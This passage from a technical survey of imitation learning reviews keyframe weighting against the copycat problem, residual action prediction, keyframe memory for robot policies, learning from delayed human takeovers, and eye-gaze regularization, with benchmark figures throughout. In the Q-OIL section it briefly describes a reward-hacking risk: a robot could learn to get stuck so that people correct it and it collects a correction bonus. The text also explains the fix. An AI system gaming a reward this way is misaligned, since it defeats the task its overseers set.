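Wen and colleagues' remedy is to make errors at change points count for more. They first train a small network $\psi$ that receives only past actions, so it can do nothing but extrapolate from them. Its squared error at each step is the action prediction error:

$$\mathrm{APE}_t=\big(\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t\big)^2$$

A large value means that the expert did something the past actions did not predict. The policy $\pi$, which sees the current and recent frames $\tilde o_t$, then trains on a weighted version of the usual loss:

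$$L=\sum_t f(\mathrm{APE}_t)\,\big(\pi(\tilde o_t)-a_t\big)^2$$

For driving, $f$ is 5 for the 10% of frames with the largest prediction errors and 1 for the rest. In the 100-step recording, ten frames get a weight of 5, including both changes, so the weights add up to 140. The copying policy's weighted error is $10/140\approx0.071$. If the other policy misreads the light only in frames with a weight of 1, its weighted error is $3/140\approx0.021$, so minimizing the weighted error now selects that policy.

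This choice of frames also helps keep the model from relying on the dashboard's brake light, because the change point is the first frame of a stop, when the light is still off.

Wen and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and on three simulated robots controlled from images. They compared it with DAgger, in which the policy acts and an expert labels the situations it reaches. The driving figures are the percentage of test routes completed in dense traffic, and the others are average rewards.

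| Method | Driving, speed given | Driving, speed withheld | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7% | 9.2% | 601 | 4 | 481 |
| Frame history | 33.0% | 25.7% | 740 | 615 | 614 |
| Frame history, change points weighted | 43.4% | 36.8% | 951 | 819 | 769 |
| DAgger | 35.2% | 28.3% | 1,034 | 822 | 699 |

When the policy could read the car's speed directly, weighting only brought the history-based policy back to the level of one that saw a single frame. History was necessary when the policy had to work out the speed from past frames, and weighting then improved the history-based policy considerably. The method needs no further help from the expert, whereas DAgger used 120,000 expert labels in the driving tests.

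When both policies were given the speed, the weighted one drove better than the unweighted one but had a higher average error on held-out demonstrations (0.0154 against 0.0140). Its error was lower at change points (0.037 against 0.048) and higher elsewhere (0.013 against 0.010). The average was higher because most frames are not change points.

Three other ways of choosing the weights all did worse than equal weights in the same driving test, which shows that it matters which frames are weighted more heavily. A general-purpose change-point detector scored 28.7%, and weighting by how rare an action is scored 20.3%. Boosting, which repeatedly raises the weight of frames that earlier policies got wrong, scored 3.0%. These comparisons are similar to a control with random highlights, but Wen and colleagues did not test their own weights on randomly chosen frames.

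With a very large weight on change points, ordinary frames counted for too little, and the car sometimes could not even stay in its lane. Wen and colleagues also warn about noisy demonstrations. A slip of the driver's hand can't be predicted from past actions, so the method treats it as a key moment and gives it a high weight.

### How much copying remains

Weighted policies still produced more predictable actions than the expert. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep moving, then replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one. The repeated frames make the car appear stationary, so a policy that relies on its previous action should keep the car still, while one that responds to the scene should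 still drive on.

| Measure | Frame history | Change points weighted | Residual action prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that changed to stopping | 40.9% | 23.0% | 16.2% |
| Error when recovering the last action from the policy's features | 0.0483 | 0.0504 | 0.0750 |
| Routes completed in dense traffic | 34.1 | 41.9 | 52.0 |

Keyframe weighting reduced copying by a little under half. The second row shows how well a small network could reconstruct the last action from the policy's internal features. Weighting barely changed this, so the features still contained the information, and the policy seems mainly to have relied on it less.

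Chuang and colleagues' own method, residual action prediction, is designed to remove that information. One part of the network takes the past frames and learns to predict the change in action, $a_t-a_{t-1}$, instead of the action itself. A second part chooses the action from the current frame and the first part's features, but training the second part does not change the first. Much of the benefit comes from this two-part structure. When the first part instead learned to predict the previous action, the policy still completed 47.0 routes, which is about 70% of the full method's improvement over plain history.

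Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, reports a case where keyframe weighting did not reduce copying. A simulated drone had to fly through forests using a camera image, a goal, its measured velocity and its own last command. A plain cloned policy matched held-out expert commands to within about 0.02 metres per second, yet failed all 60 of its missions. To test what the policies relied on, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another moment. The correct commands at two such moments typically differ by 1.13 metres per second.

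| Policy | Change when last command swapped | Change when velocity swapped | Change when image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.85 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| Cloning without the last command | – | 1.17 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| Keyframe weighting | 0.88 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

Without the last command as an input, the policy copied the measured velocity, which is nearly equal to that command, rather than using the image. The keyframe-weighted policy, which also trained on three rounds of DAgger data, followed its last command as closely as the plain policy did. It completed 15.6% of 180 missions, compared with 21.1% for an unweighted policy after one round of DAgger, a difference that could be due to chance. The weighting may have failed because a drone's commands change gradually. Lee's weights grow with the size of the change, but the last command may remain a good guess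 even in frames with a high weight.

Another way to expose copying is to keep the past the same and change what the car should do next. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested this with a benchmark built from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Dataset. They kept the first second of 3,888 scenes, then searched the lane map to add destinations the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight. This produced about 9,096 test cases. The planner controls the car throughout, so its errors can accumulate.

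An imitation-based planner reached the goal in 51% of the original scenes but only 20.6% of the benchmark cases. Much of this drop occurred because the planner followed the most probable of its six predicted paths, ignoring the new goal, so it is not evidence of copying. If 3,888 of the 9,096 cases use the original goals, a planner that ignores the goal and succeeds in 51% of those would score about 22%. When the planner instead followed the predicted path that ended nearest the goal, it scored 30.8%, which is the fairer figure.

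Combining imitation with reinforcement learning raised this to 49.6%. The combined planner copied less and almost never got stuck, but it collided in 22% of cases, up from 16%, and left the road in 27%, up from 9%.

### Which feature of the moment

Wen and colleagues' loss weights the error for each frame as a whole, so the weight applies equally to everything in the frame. When a traffic light turns green, the car in front often moves off too, and a pedestrian may have just finished crossing. A policy could learn to start driving in response to any of these cues.

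Suppose a dataset contains 20 starts at a traffic light, and in 19 of them the car in front moves off as the light changes. A policy that only follows the car in front gets one start wrong, and a weight of 5 makes that error count five times as much. If the two events coincide in all 20 starts, following the car and following the light give the same error whatever the weights are, because weighting cannot add a missing counterexample. Weighting does work against copying the last action, because every point where the action changes is a counterexample to that rule. To distinguish between the light and the car in front, the system needs other information, such as a gaze mask, which marks a place in the image rather than a time.

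### Key frames as a memory

Key moments can also serve as input to a policy. Many tasks require memory. For example, a robot that has to add two spoonfuls of sugar cannot tell from the current image how many it has already added. *BPP* (Big Picture Policies; Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy the current frame and a few key frames from its past instead of a long history.

For each task, the researchers describe the event that matters, such as picking up a mug or opening a drawer. About once a second, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, receives the latest wrist-camera image and usually has to say whether the event has just happened. With $\phi(o_t)=1$ for yes and 0 for no, the key frames are

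$$\mathcal K=\{t:\phi(o_t)=1\ \text{and}\ \phi(o_{t-1})=0\}$$

When the model answers yes several times in a row, only the first yes counts as a key frame, so a drawer that stays open for ten seconds gives one key frame instead of ten. Because the model takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer, the policy gets no key frame less than 3 seconds old during training, so it learns to act with the same delay it will have in use.

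Mark and colleagues accept the usual explanation that policies with long histories fail because they learn spurious correlations, and conclude that the main cause of these correlations is poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, while demonstrations show only a few, mostly successful ones. A robot that misses the sugar twice has a history unlike any in its training data, even though the state of its task hasn't changed.

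One test used a simulated robot that enters the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions change each time. The robot has to know how many digits it has already entered. An added loss trained the image encoder to predict this number, which ought to be the most helpful hint possible. Predictions improved on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%. The share of buttons the robot pressed correctly fell from 56% to 19%.

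So even an extra label for the right quantity does not determine which features the network uses to predict it. In expert recordings, the number of digits entered also correlates with elapsed time and the operator's rhythm. The network could have relied on either, although Mark and colleagues did not identify which features it used. As they added demonstrations of a mug-swapping task, a policy with an ordinary history first got worse and then caught up with BPP. This supports the coverage explanation, but coverage is not the only factor, since predicting 50 future actions at a time instead of 10 also made the learned features generalize better to the policy's own attempts.

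Mark and colleagues compared BPP with three other methods on a real two-armed robot. The first used only the current frame, and the second used four or five evenly spaced past frames. The third, past-token prediction, trains the second kind of policy to predict its past actions as well.

| Task | Current frame | Evenly spaced history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
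| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap the mug in a coffee machine | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Unstack three pieces and restack them in order | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Mean over the four tasks | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

The stacking figures include credit for partial progress. BPP and past-token prediction each completed the task in only 2 of 18 attempts. The evenly spaced frames are a useful comparison because they also give a short summary of the past but are chosen without regard to its content. Randomly chosen frames, equal in number to BPP's, would have been a stricter control.

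In simulation, the three tasks were entering the fixed password, entering a four-digit password that changed each time, and putting two lemons into a bowl, where they became invisible, before pressing a button. On all three, BPP did better than every method without access to the true state of the task. On the changing password, it even beat a policy that was given the number of buttons already pressed.

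One failure closely resembles the example of the cup and the gripper. In the marshmallow task, the vision-language model is asked whether marshmallows have just dropped into the bowl, but it is instructed to answer yes if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before, which can be true even when the gripper was empty. Mark and colleagues saw the model count an empty-handed drop as a handful, and the robot pressed the button too early. Such errors were rare, and on the mug task, using a frame that always contained the needed information raised success only from 60% to 70%.

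### Takeovers that come too late

When a robot goes wrong and its human supervisor takes control, the takeover is a natural flag, but it marks when the supervisor reacted, which is later than the mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path and a supervisor who steps in just before it hits a tree. The correction teaches the robot to avoid trees but not to stay on the path.

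HG-DAgger trains a policy on the actions people take after they take over control. In a test with a simulated humanoid robot and a program acting as the supervisor, average reward fell as the supervisor's reactions slowed. With datasets of equal size, it was 4,165 when the supervisor reacted quickly, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one.

A simple correction is to treat the steps just before each takeover as bad, but it is hard to choose how many. Suppose a car makes its mistake at step 12 and the driver takes over at step 35. Marking the previous five steps as bad covers only steps 30 to 34 and misses the mistake, while marking the previous 30 includes the mistake along with 29 other steps that may have been fine.

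Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, uses such a window. In a highway simulation with human supervisors, policies trained with it crashed or left the road in every run, even after Zhu and colleagues adjusted which steps counted as good. HG-DAgger, which ignores the steps before the takeover, failed in 85% of runs.

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, failed 34% of the time. The supervisor rates each delay afterwards on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. The method assumes that people take over when the total error over the last few steps exceeds what they will tolerate, and that a later takeover means a higher tolerance. A stretch that led to a takeover must therefore contain more total error than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the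 stretch that led to the takeover. A model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn from these comparisons how much error each step contains, and the policy then learns to avoid high-error actions as well as to imitate the supervisor.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with the delay that the supervisor had been asked to aim for, the failure rate rose to 58%. They also added random errors to expert actions and trained the model to predict the size of those errors. Without this training, when the model learned only from comparisons between stretches, the policy failed in 99% of runs. As with preferences between clips, a total for a whole stretch does not show which step was at fault.

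Data from real supervisors support the idea that people react to accumulated trouble. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. Stalled or reversed progress over the preceding steps distinguished takeovers from other moments.

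This timing creates a risk for methods that reward the person's corrections. Reinforcement learning usually values an action partly by the rewards that follow it. If a correction earns a bonus of 1 and each earlier step receives 99% of the next step's value, an action 20 steps before the takeover receives about 0.82. That action may be the one that got the robot stuck, in which case the robot would learn to get stuck so that a person corrects it.

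Q-OIL prevents this by learning two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the policy. The other counts only the task reward, and the first estimate uses it for the value of all future steps. The bonus therefore raises the value of the correction but not of the actions before it.

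## Eye gaze as a guide for imitation and reward

If the traffic light and the car in front both change in the frame in which a driver sets off, a learning system cannot tell which one the driver responded to just by giving that frame extra weight. Knowing where the driver was looking may help. Researchers have used gaze recordings to train game-playing agents, simulated cars, robot arms and reward models.

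*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) sorts most of these methods into three families. The first trains the policy to rely less on places where the person did not look, either through an added loss or through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The second filters or crops the image around the gaze. The third trains a single network to predict both the gaze and the action. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021), which takes the third approach, reviews an earlier driving study in which filtering the image by gaze reduced the error in predicted steering angles on unseen tasks by 17%. Controlling dropout by gaze reduced that error by 24%, though neither figure measures driving performance.

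### From fixations to a gaze mask

A mask built from a single gaze position would miss much of what a player is using, because people act partly on what they saw a moment earlier. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore combine the gaze positions from up to $k$ frames before and after frame $i$:

$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal N\big([x_{i+j},y_{i+j}],\;\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big)$$

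Each term is a round, soft-edged spot centred on the gaze position $(x_{i+j},y_{i+j})$, and $\gamma$ sets its width. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both below 1, so spots from more distant frames are fainter and wider. Rescaling the sum to run from 0 to 1 gives the gaze mask $g_i$. For Atari, the researchers set $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.99$, so a spot from five frames away has about 17% of the weight of the current one and is 5% wider.

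Adding up the spots gives more weight to fixations, in which the eyes rest on one place, than to saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Suppose the window covers five frames on each side of the current one, and the eyes rest on an enemy ship in every frame except the next, when they pass over the score display. The ship gets a total weight of about 4.2, and the score display gets 0.7.

The past half of the window represents the player's short-term memory. The future half is included because players tend to look at objects that are about to matter. A policy can benefit from future gaze because the mask is used only in the training loss and isn't required during play.

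*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested such a window in simulated driving. Its maps use a similar formula, but the spots mark objects that a vision-language model picked out as important. Policies averaged a driving score of 41.0 with spots from the current frame and the four before it, compared with 28.3 with the current frame alone. Some of this gain may come from filling in objects that the detector missed in a single frame, which is one of the paper's reasons for using a window.

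### When the eyes lead the hands

The gap between looking and acting can be long in manual work. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of people who controlled a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. When people cleared a table, their eyes settled near the next object a median of 1.67 seconds before the gripper closed on it. Their eyes settled near where the object would go 0.93 seconds before the gripper opened, while the object was still on its way.

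This lead can make a mask misleading. Suppose a person is carrying a cup to a bin and already looking at the bin. A mask based on the current frame's gaze covers only the bin, so a loss that penalizes reliance on anything outside the mask would discourage the policy from tracking the cup it is holding. Including earlier gaze would add the cup, but only if the window reaches back far enough. At the robot's 30 frames a second, 0.93 seconds is 28 frames, and the Atari setting of $\alpha=0.7$ would give gaze from that far back a weight below 0.0001. A window that is too long also marks objects the person has finished with.

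Zhou and colleagues tested how much the timing matters in a task where a robot had to catch a rolling ball and drop it into a bin. They marked gaze with a crosshair on the robot's camera image. During training, the crosshair showed where the person looked. When the robot acted alone, a small network predicted the gaze position. For comparison, they trained policies with crosshairs from other sources and ran each policy 50 times.

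| Position of the crosshair | Success |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% |
| Where the ball should be 0.54 seconds later | 38% |
| Where the ball is now | 12% |
| Random | 10% |
| No crosshair | 14% |

Marking the ball's current position worked no better than marking a random one, even though the crosshair was on the right object. The robot needed information about where the ball was going, and people's eyes had settled near the catching point almost a second before their arms started to move. Human gaze did better than the calculated future position, but the difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that gaze contains more information than a good forecast. The random-highlight control does rule out the possibility that any crosshair would have helped.

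Gaze can also act as a live instruction. In Zuo, Li and colleagues' *Gaze2Act* (2026), a user wearing eye-tracking glasses looks at one of several similar objects to show a robot which to pick up. The system uses the exact gaze point only until the robot makes contact, since the eyes guide the approach. It doesn't have to infer why the user is looking at the object, because the user looks at it to choose it.

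### The coverage loss

In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Short and colleagues (2020) use gaze to correct for what a network misses. They first compared people's gaze in six Atari games with the screen regions that affected a trained agent's choices. The two matched best when both came from the same game. In Breakout, however, the agent relied on more of the screen than people looked at.

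People can notice things without looking straight at them, so Saran and colleagues wanted a loss that penalizes a network for ignoring the places people looked at but not for using others. Let $g_{ij}$ be the share of gaze at position $(i,j)$ and $f'_{ij}$ the share of activity there in the network's last convolutional layer, the last layer that still has the layout of an image. The coverage loss is

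$$\mathrm{CGL}(g,f')=\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}\log\frac{g_{ij}+\epsilon}{f'_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A position without gaze has $g_{ij}=0$ and adds nothing to the sum, which is why the researchers describe unattended regions as free of any penalty.

That description is true only of the individual terms. The network's shares add up to 1, so more activity in one place means less elsewhere. Suppose 80% of the gaze falls on the ball and 20% on the paddle, while the network puts 40% of its activity on the ball, 20% on the paddle and 40% elsewhere. The loss is $0.8\log 2\approx0.55$. It reaches zero only when the 40% elsewhere shifts to the ball, which makes the network's map identical to the gaze map. The coverage loss is therefore a form of matching, although it is more sensitive to missed regions than to extra ones.

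For imitation, the complete loss is $(1-w)L_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathrm{CGL}$, where $w$ sets the weight given to gaze. Trained on 15 minutes of play, behaviour cloning with the coverage loss beat plain behaviour cloning in 19 of 20 games. The average improvement was 95%, but more than half of that came from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. The average improvement across the other 19 games was 42%.

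Saran and colleagues also tried replacing gaze with a map of motion on the screen, which can be made without a person. They tested this with a variant of behaviour cloning that has to infer the demonstrator's actions from the images. With 300 minutes of play, gaze improved scores by an average of 344% and motion by 213%, but almost all of this difference came from one game, Centipede. Across the other 16 games with both percentages, gaze and motion each improved scores by an average of about 108%. With only 15 minutes of play, gaze kept a modest lead when Centipede was excluded. In these experiments, the motion map therefore provided much of the benefit of gaze.

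Another control tested AGIL, an older method that gives the network a second copy of the image, filtered by predicted gaze. With 300 minutes of play, AGIL improved on plain behaviour cloning by 52%. The same network improved on it by 28% when both copies were unfiltered, so about half of AGIL's advantage came from the network's larger size.

### Gaze in reward learning

The coverage loss can also guide a reward model. T-REX learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It takes excerpts from two of them and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network to give the excerpt from the better demonstration a higher total reward. Saran and colleagues add the coverage loss for every frame of both excerpts. As with Karalus's marked steps, the network still has to learn from the rankings whether what happens in the marked part is good or bad.

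With 30 minutes of demonstrations, this raised the trained policy's score in 15 of 20 games, by 390% on average. The median gain, about 71%, is more informative. The largest percentage gain was in Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37, but plain behaviour cloning scored over 1,600 in the same game. Some other gains were substantial, such as a rise from 46 to 387 in Breakout. A map of what affected the reward network showed that it had learned to rely on the ball, unlike the network trained without gaze.

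The effect on a given game sometimes reversed between amounts of data. The Phoenix score rose from 304 to 503 with 30 minutes of data but fell from 4,322 to 2,124 with 300 minutes, while Ms. Pac-Man got worse with 30 minutes and better with 300. Each score is an average over 30 plays of a trained policy, which does not capture how much results vary between training runs.

None of the reward experiments deliberately included a spurious correlate, but Saran and colleagues added one for behaviour cloning by writing the previous action on the screen. This lowered scores by 34% on average with gaze and by 48% without it, so gaze removed only part of the harm. On these altered screens, the gaze-trained policies scored 571% higher on average than the plain ones, but the game Hero, where plain cloning fell to 110 points, dominates that average too. The median advantage is 49%.

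### The assumption behind GABRIL

Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a formal argument for why gaze should help against causal confusion. They divide everything behind an image into causal factors $s$, which a good decision depends on, and confounders $t$, which it does not. In the driving example, $s$ includes the pedestrian and $t$ the brake light. Their assumption is that changing the confounders does not change the gaze $g$:

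$$P(g\mid do(s,t))=P(g\mid do(s,t'))$$

The notation $do(s,t)$ means setting the factors to these values by intervention rather than observing them. The goal is a robust policy whose actions stay the same when only the confounders change.

Now split the policy into an image encoder $\psi$, which turns the observation $o$ into features, and a function $f$ that chooses the action, so that $\pi(o)=f(\psi(o))$. Suppose a function $\phi$ computes the gaze exactly from the features, $g=\phi(\psi(o))$, and is invertible, so that the gaze also determines the features. Then

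$$\pi(o)=f(\phi^{-1}(g))$$

The action now depends on the image only through the gaze. The confounders do not affect the gaze, so they cannot affect the action, and the policy is robust to them.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain why neither condition holds exactly. Even an expert sometimes looks at a distraction. A driver who glances at the dashboard whenever the car slows down would produce a mask that covers the brake light in the frames where it does the most harm. Invertibility would leave the policy with too little information. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player should flee from a ghost at some times and chase it at others, and the ghost's colour shows which. Two screens can have the same gaze positions but require opposite actions, and a policy that knows only the gaze must treat them alike. Robustness alone is also not enough, because a policy that always takes the same action is perfectly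 robust.

The actual method, GABRIL, therefore keeps the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss and adds a term for gaze:

$$L=L_{BC}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_i\lVert\phi(\psi(o_i))-g_i\rVert_F^2$$

The sum runs over the $N$ frames with gaze, $M$ is the number of values in each mask, and the norm adds up squared differences. The function $\phi$ has no adjustable parameters. At each position in the last convolutional layer, it averages the size of the activations, then it applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. It is far from invertible because many different features produce the same average. The features can therefore still carry information about confounders, and the proposition does not bound how much. The proposition motivates the loss but does not guarantee that the trained policy is robust.

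### Results in games and driving

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. They trained eight policies per game with each method, on the normal screen and on a confounded one that displays the previous action. The table gives the average gain over behaviour cloning on the same type of screen. OREO, from Park and colleagues, randomly hides whole objects during training and does not use gaze data.

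| Method | Use of gaze | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input channel | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Second copy of the image, filtered by gaze | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Contrastive | Comparison with copies blurred on or off the gaze | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Coverage loss | Loss on regions the network misses | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GRIL | Joint prediction of gaze and action | 5.2% | 12.8% |
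| Gaze-modulated dropout | More dropout away from the gaze | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | Activations matched to the gaze mask | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO | None | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | Both | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| GABRIL with OREO | Activations matched to the gaze mask | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Adding gaze as another input, as ViSaRL does, made policies worse on average. The extra input adds information but does not stop the network from using the number on the screen. The methods that trained the network to rely less on regions outside the gaze did better.

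GABRIL outperformed OREO only in the confounded games. On normal screens, OREO did equally well without using gaze, so general regularization may account for some of GABRIL's gain there. Gaze was more useful when the screen contained a strong spurious correlate away from where players looked, which is the case the theory addresses.

GABRIL's effect varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. In confounded Frostbite, it raised the score from 991 to 1,602, close to the 1,652 that plain cloning reached on the normal screen. It recovered less than half of the lost score in Demon Attack and Qbert, and almost none in UpNDown. On normal screens, it scored slightly below plain cloning in Assault, Enduro and RoadRunner.

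The coverage loss improved scores by only 1.4% here, far less than the 95% in Saran and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the demonstrations may explain much of the gap. Saran and colleagues used Atari-HEAD, in which the game pauses at every frame, so players had time to look at everything relevant before acting. The GABRIL players saw 10 to 20 frames a second. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that plain cloning did poorly on Atari-HEAD, and a low starting score makes percentage gains look larger.

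For driving, they used the CARLA simulator to record 200 demonstrations of ten tasks that seemed likely to cause causal confusion. GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones, more than any other method they tested. These figures come from one trained policy per method, so they are less certain than the Atari averages.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not report a control with random gaze. This matters because the number in confounded Atari always appears in the same place, away from the action. A fixed mask over the middle of the screen would also train the network to ignore the number. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the players' eye movements contributed. The researchers also state that GABRIL does not address the copycat problem. An object in the right place can reveal past movement, and a mask over that object leaves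 the information available.

AutoFocus-IL reuses GABRIL's driving data, and several of the same researchers worked on both. Training with its maps of important objects, which are made without gaze data, gave driving scores of 62.4 on seen routes and 30.2 on new ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for plain cloning. The best gaze-based method scored about two points lower on each, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. AutoFocus-IL penalizes activity outside its map, while GABRIL matches activity to the mask, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of map quality. It does show that gains of this size do not require recorded gaze when a vision-language model can name the relevant objects.

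### Gaze-regularized robot policies

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, apply gaze to the attention weights inside such a model. The model divides each image into patches. In the last layer that combines vision and language, a summary of the instruction assigns an attention weight $S_j$ to each patch $j$. The added loss compares these weights with the share of gaze $G_j$ on each patch:

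$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

This is nearly the same formula as the coverage loss, with attention weights in place of activations. As before, matching the weights does not guarantee that the output depends on them.

Robot datasets rarely include gaze, so Pani and Yang used a network that predicts it from short video clips. They tested the method on LIBERO-Spatial, ten simulated tasks in which a robot picks up a bowl identified by its location and puts it on a plate. The success rate rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. Most of the improvement came from two tasks. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, and from 70% to 100% when it was on a wooden cabinet. The gaze-trained model did worse when the bowl was on a cookie box or in a drawer.

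Success depended on what the gaze map contained. A uniform target, which gives every patch the same share, reduced success to 57.1%. DeepGaze, which predicts gaze from single frames, gave 86.3%, about the same as no gaze. Training the better predictor further on recorded human gaze gave 94.8%, so the recorded gaze brought no measurable improvement in this benchmark.

The video-based predictor's map may help partly by showing where the demonstrated movement is going. The predictor uses frames before and after the current one, and in a demonstration those frames show the arm moving towards its target. This information is useful, but it need not come from how people look at things.

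Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected real gaze on a larger scale for *GazeAct*. Twenty people recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks with a two-armed robot while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the robot's camera feed. The researchers trained policies on 18 of the tasks and ran each policy 100 times per task. Adding the gaze loss raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. Success rose on every task, by between 3 percentage points (hitting a nail) and 25 (putting a cup on a plate). The same loss also improved a different model, OpenVLA, by about 10 points on six tasks.

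Half of the trials used altered scenes, for example with objects in new places or unfamiliar distractors nearby. If gaze helped mainly by breaking the policy's reliance on spurious correlates, its advantage should have been larger in these trials, but it was 10.0 points in the altered scenes and 11.0 in the familiar ones. The results fit a general improvement in finding the target better than they fit a specific cure for causal confusion.

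Zhou and colleagues tested the same kind of attention loss on their own robot, using recorded gaze and the original loss weight. They compared it with plain training and with their crosshair, running 50 trials for each result.

| Task | Plain training | Attention loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of a named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
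| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Mean | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The attention loss helped on average but halved success at folding the towel. This may be because a towel has no single point that determines the next movement, so a policy may need to watch several edges at once, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation. The crosshair did better on every task. Part of its advantage comes from giving the policy new information while the robot acts, since removing it at that stage lowered bowl-stacking success from 72% to 58%.

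### What the GazeAct ablations test

Pani and colleagues varied the target of the attention loss and its weight $\lambda$ on six of their tasks. Gaze helped more on these tasks than on average, with a mean gain of 14 points.

| What they varied | Setting | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Target for attention | None | 59.5% |
| | Uniform over the image | 49.5% |
| | Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| | Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
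| | Human gaze | 73.5% |
| Loss weight with human gaze | 0.001 | 73.5% |
| | 0.01 | 58.0% |
| | 10 | 38.0% |

In the upper half of the table, the uniform and central targets did worse than no target, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any added constraint on the attention weights improves training. Predicted gaze achieved 55% of the gain from human gaze, so a network that has learned where people usually look can supply much of the benefit, though real recordings worked better on these tasks.

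Uniform and central targets are weak controls because they misdirect the model's attention. A uniform target trains the model to spread its attention over the whole image, which makes a small object harder to find. Human gaze is both concentrated and aimed at the right place, so this control can't separate the two effects. Shuffling the recorded gaze between frames or demonstrations would keep it concentrated but break its link to what is happening at each moment. Using a mask around the object named in the instruction would test whether eye movements contain any information beyond the object's location. Pani and colleagues ran neither comparison.

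The lower half of the table shows that gaze helps only within a narrow range of weights. At a weight of 0.01, ten times the best setting, human gaze no longer helped. Pani and Yang found the same pattern in simulation across four groups of tasks, where success was 82.0% without gaze, 90.8% with a weight of 0.001, 82.2% with 0.01 and 41.6% with 10. Like the coverage loss, this loss reaches its minimum only when the model's attention is identical to the gaze. With a small weight, the action loss can override the gaze where the two conflict, but a large weight pulls the model's attention away from the gripper, the table edge or anything else that people handled without looking at it.

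No experiment trained a policy with a spurious cue where people were looking, such as a blue coaster under the cup in every demonstration. At the resolution of image patches, gaze on the cup would also cover the coaster, so a policy that reaches for blue coasters could match the human gaze perfectly. The researchers moved the cup or changed nearby objects in some of the altered scenes, but without such a cue in training, their results cannot show whether gaze training reduces, preserves or strengthens reliance on it.

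### Where gaze departs from what matters

Distraction is the most obvious way for gaze to mislead, and existing datasets contain less of it than ordinary work would. Banayeeanzade and colleagues told players to look only at the monitor and discarded every episode in which someone was distracted or played badly. This filtering makes their assumption about confounders more realistic for the experiment, but it would be harder to do in a busy kitchen or on a real road, where an observer cannot always tell a distraction from a useful glance.

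Peripheral vision causes the opposite error, since people respond to things they never look at directly. A driver looking far ahead can still use the road edges to stay in lane. Gong and colleagues consider this one of the main difficulties with gaze, because the tracker reports a single point while the person uses a wide field of view. Widening the spots covers more of what people see peripherally, but also more irrelevant objects. When Pani and Yang kept the image sharp only around the predicted gaze point, success on LIBERO-Spatial fell to 78.5%, about seven points below training without gaze, probably because the policy lost detail it needed from the rest of the scene.

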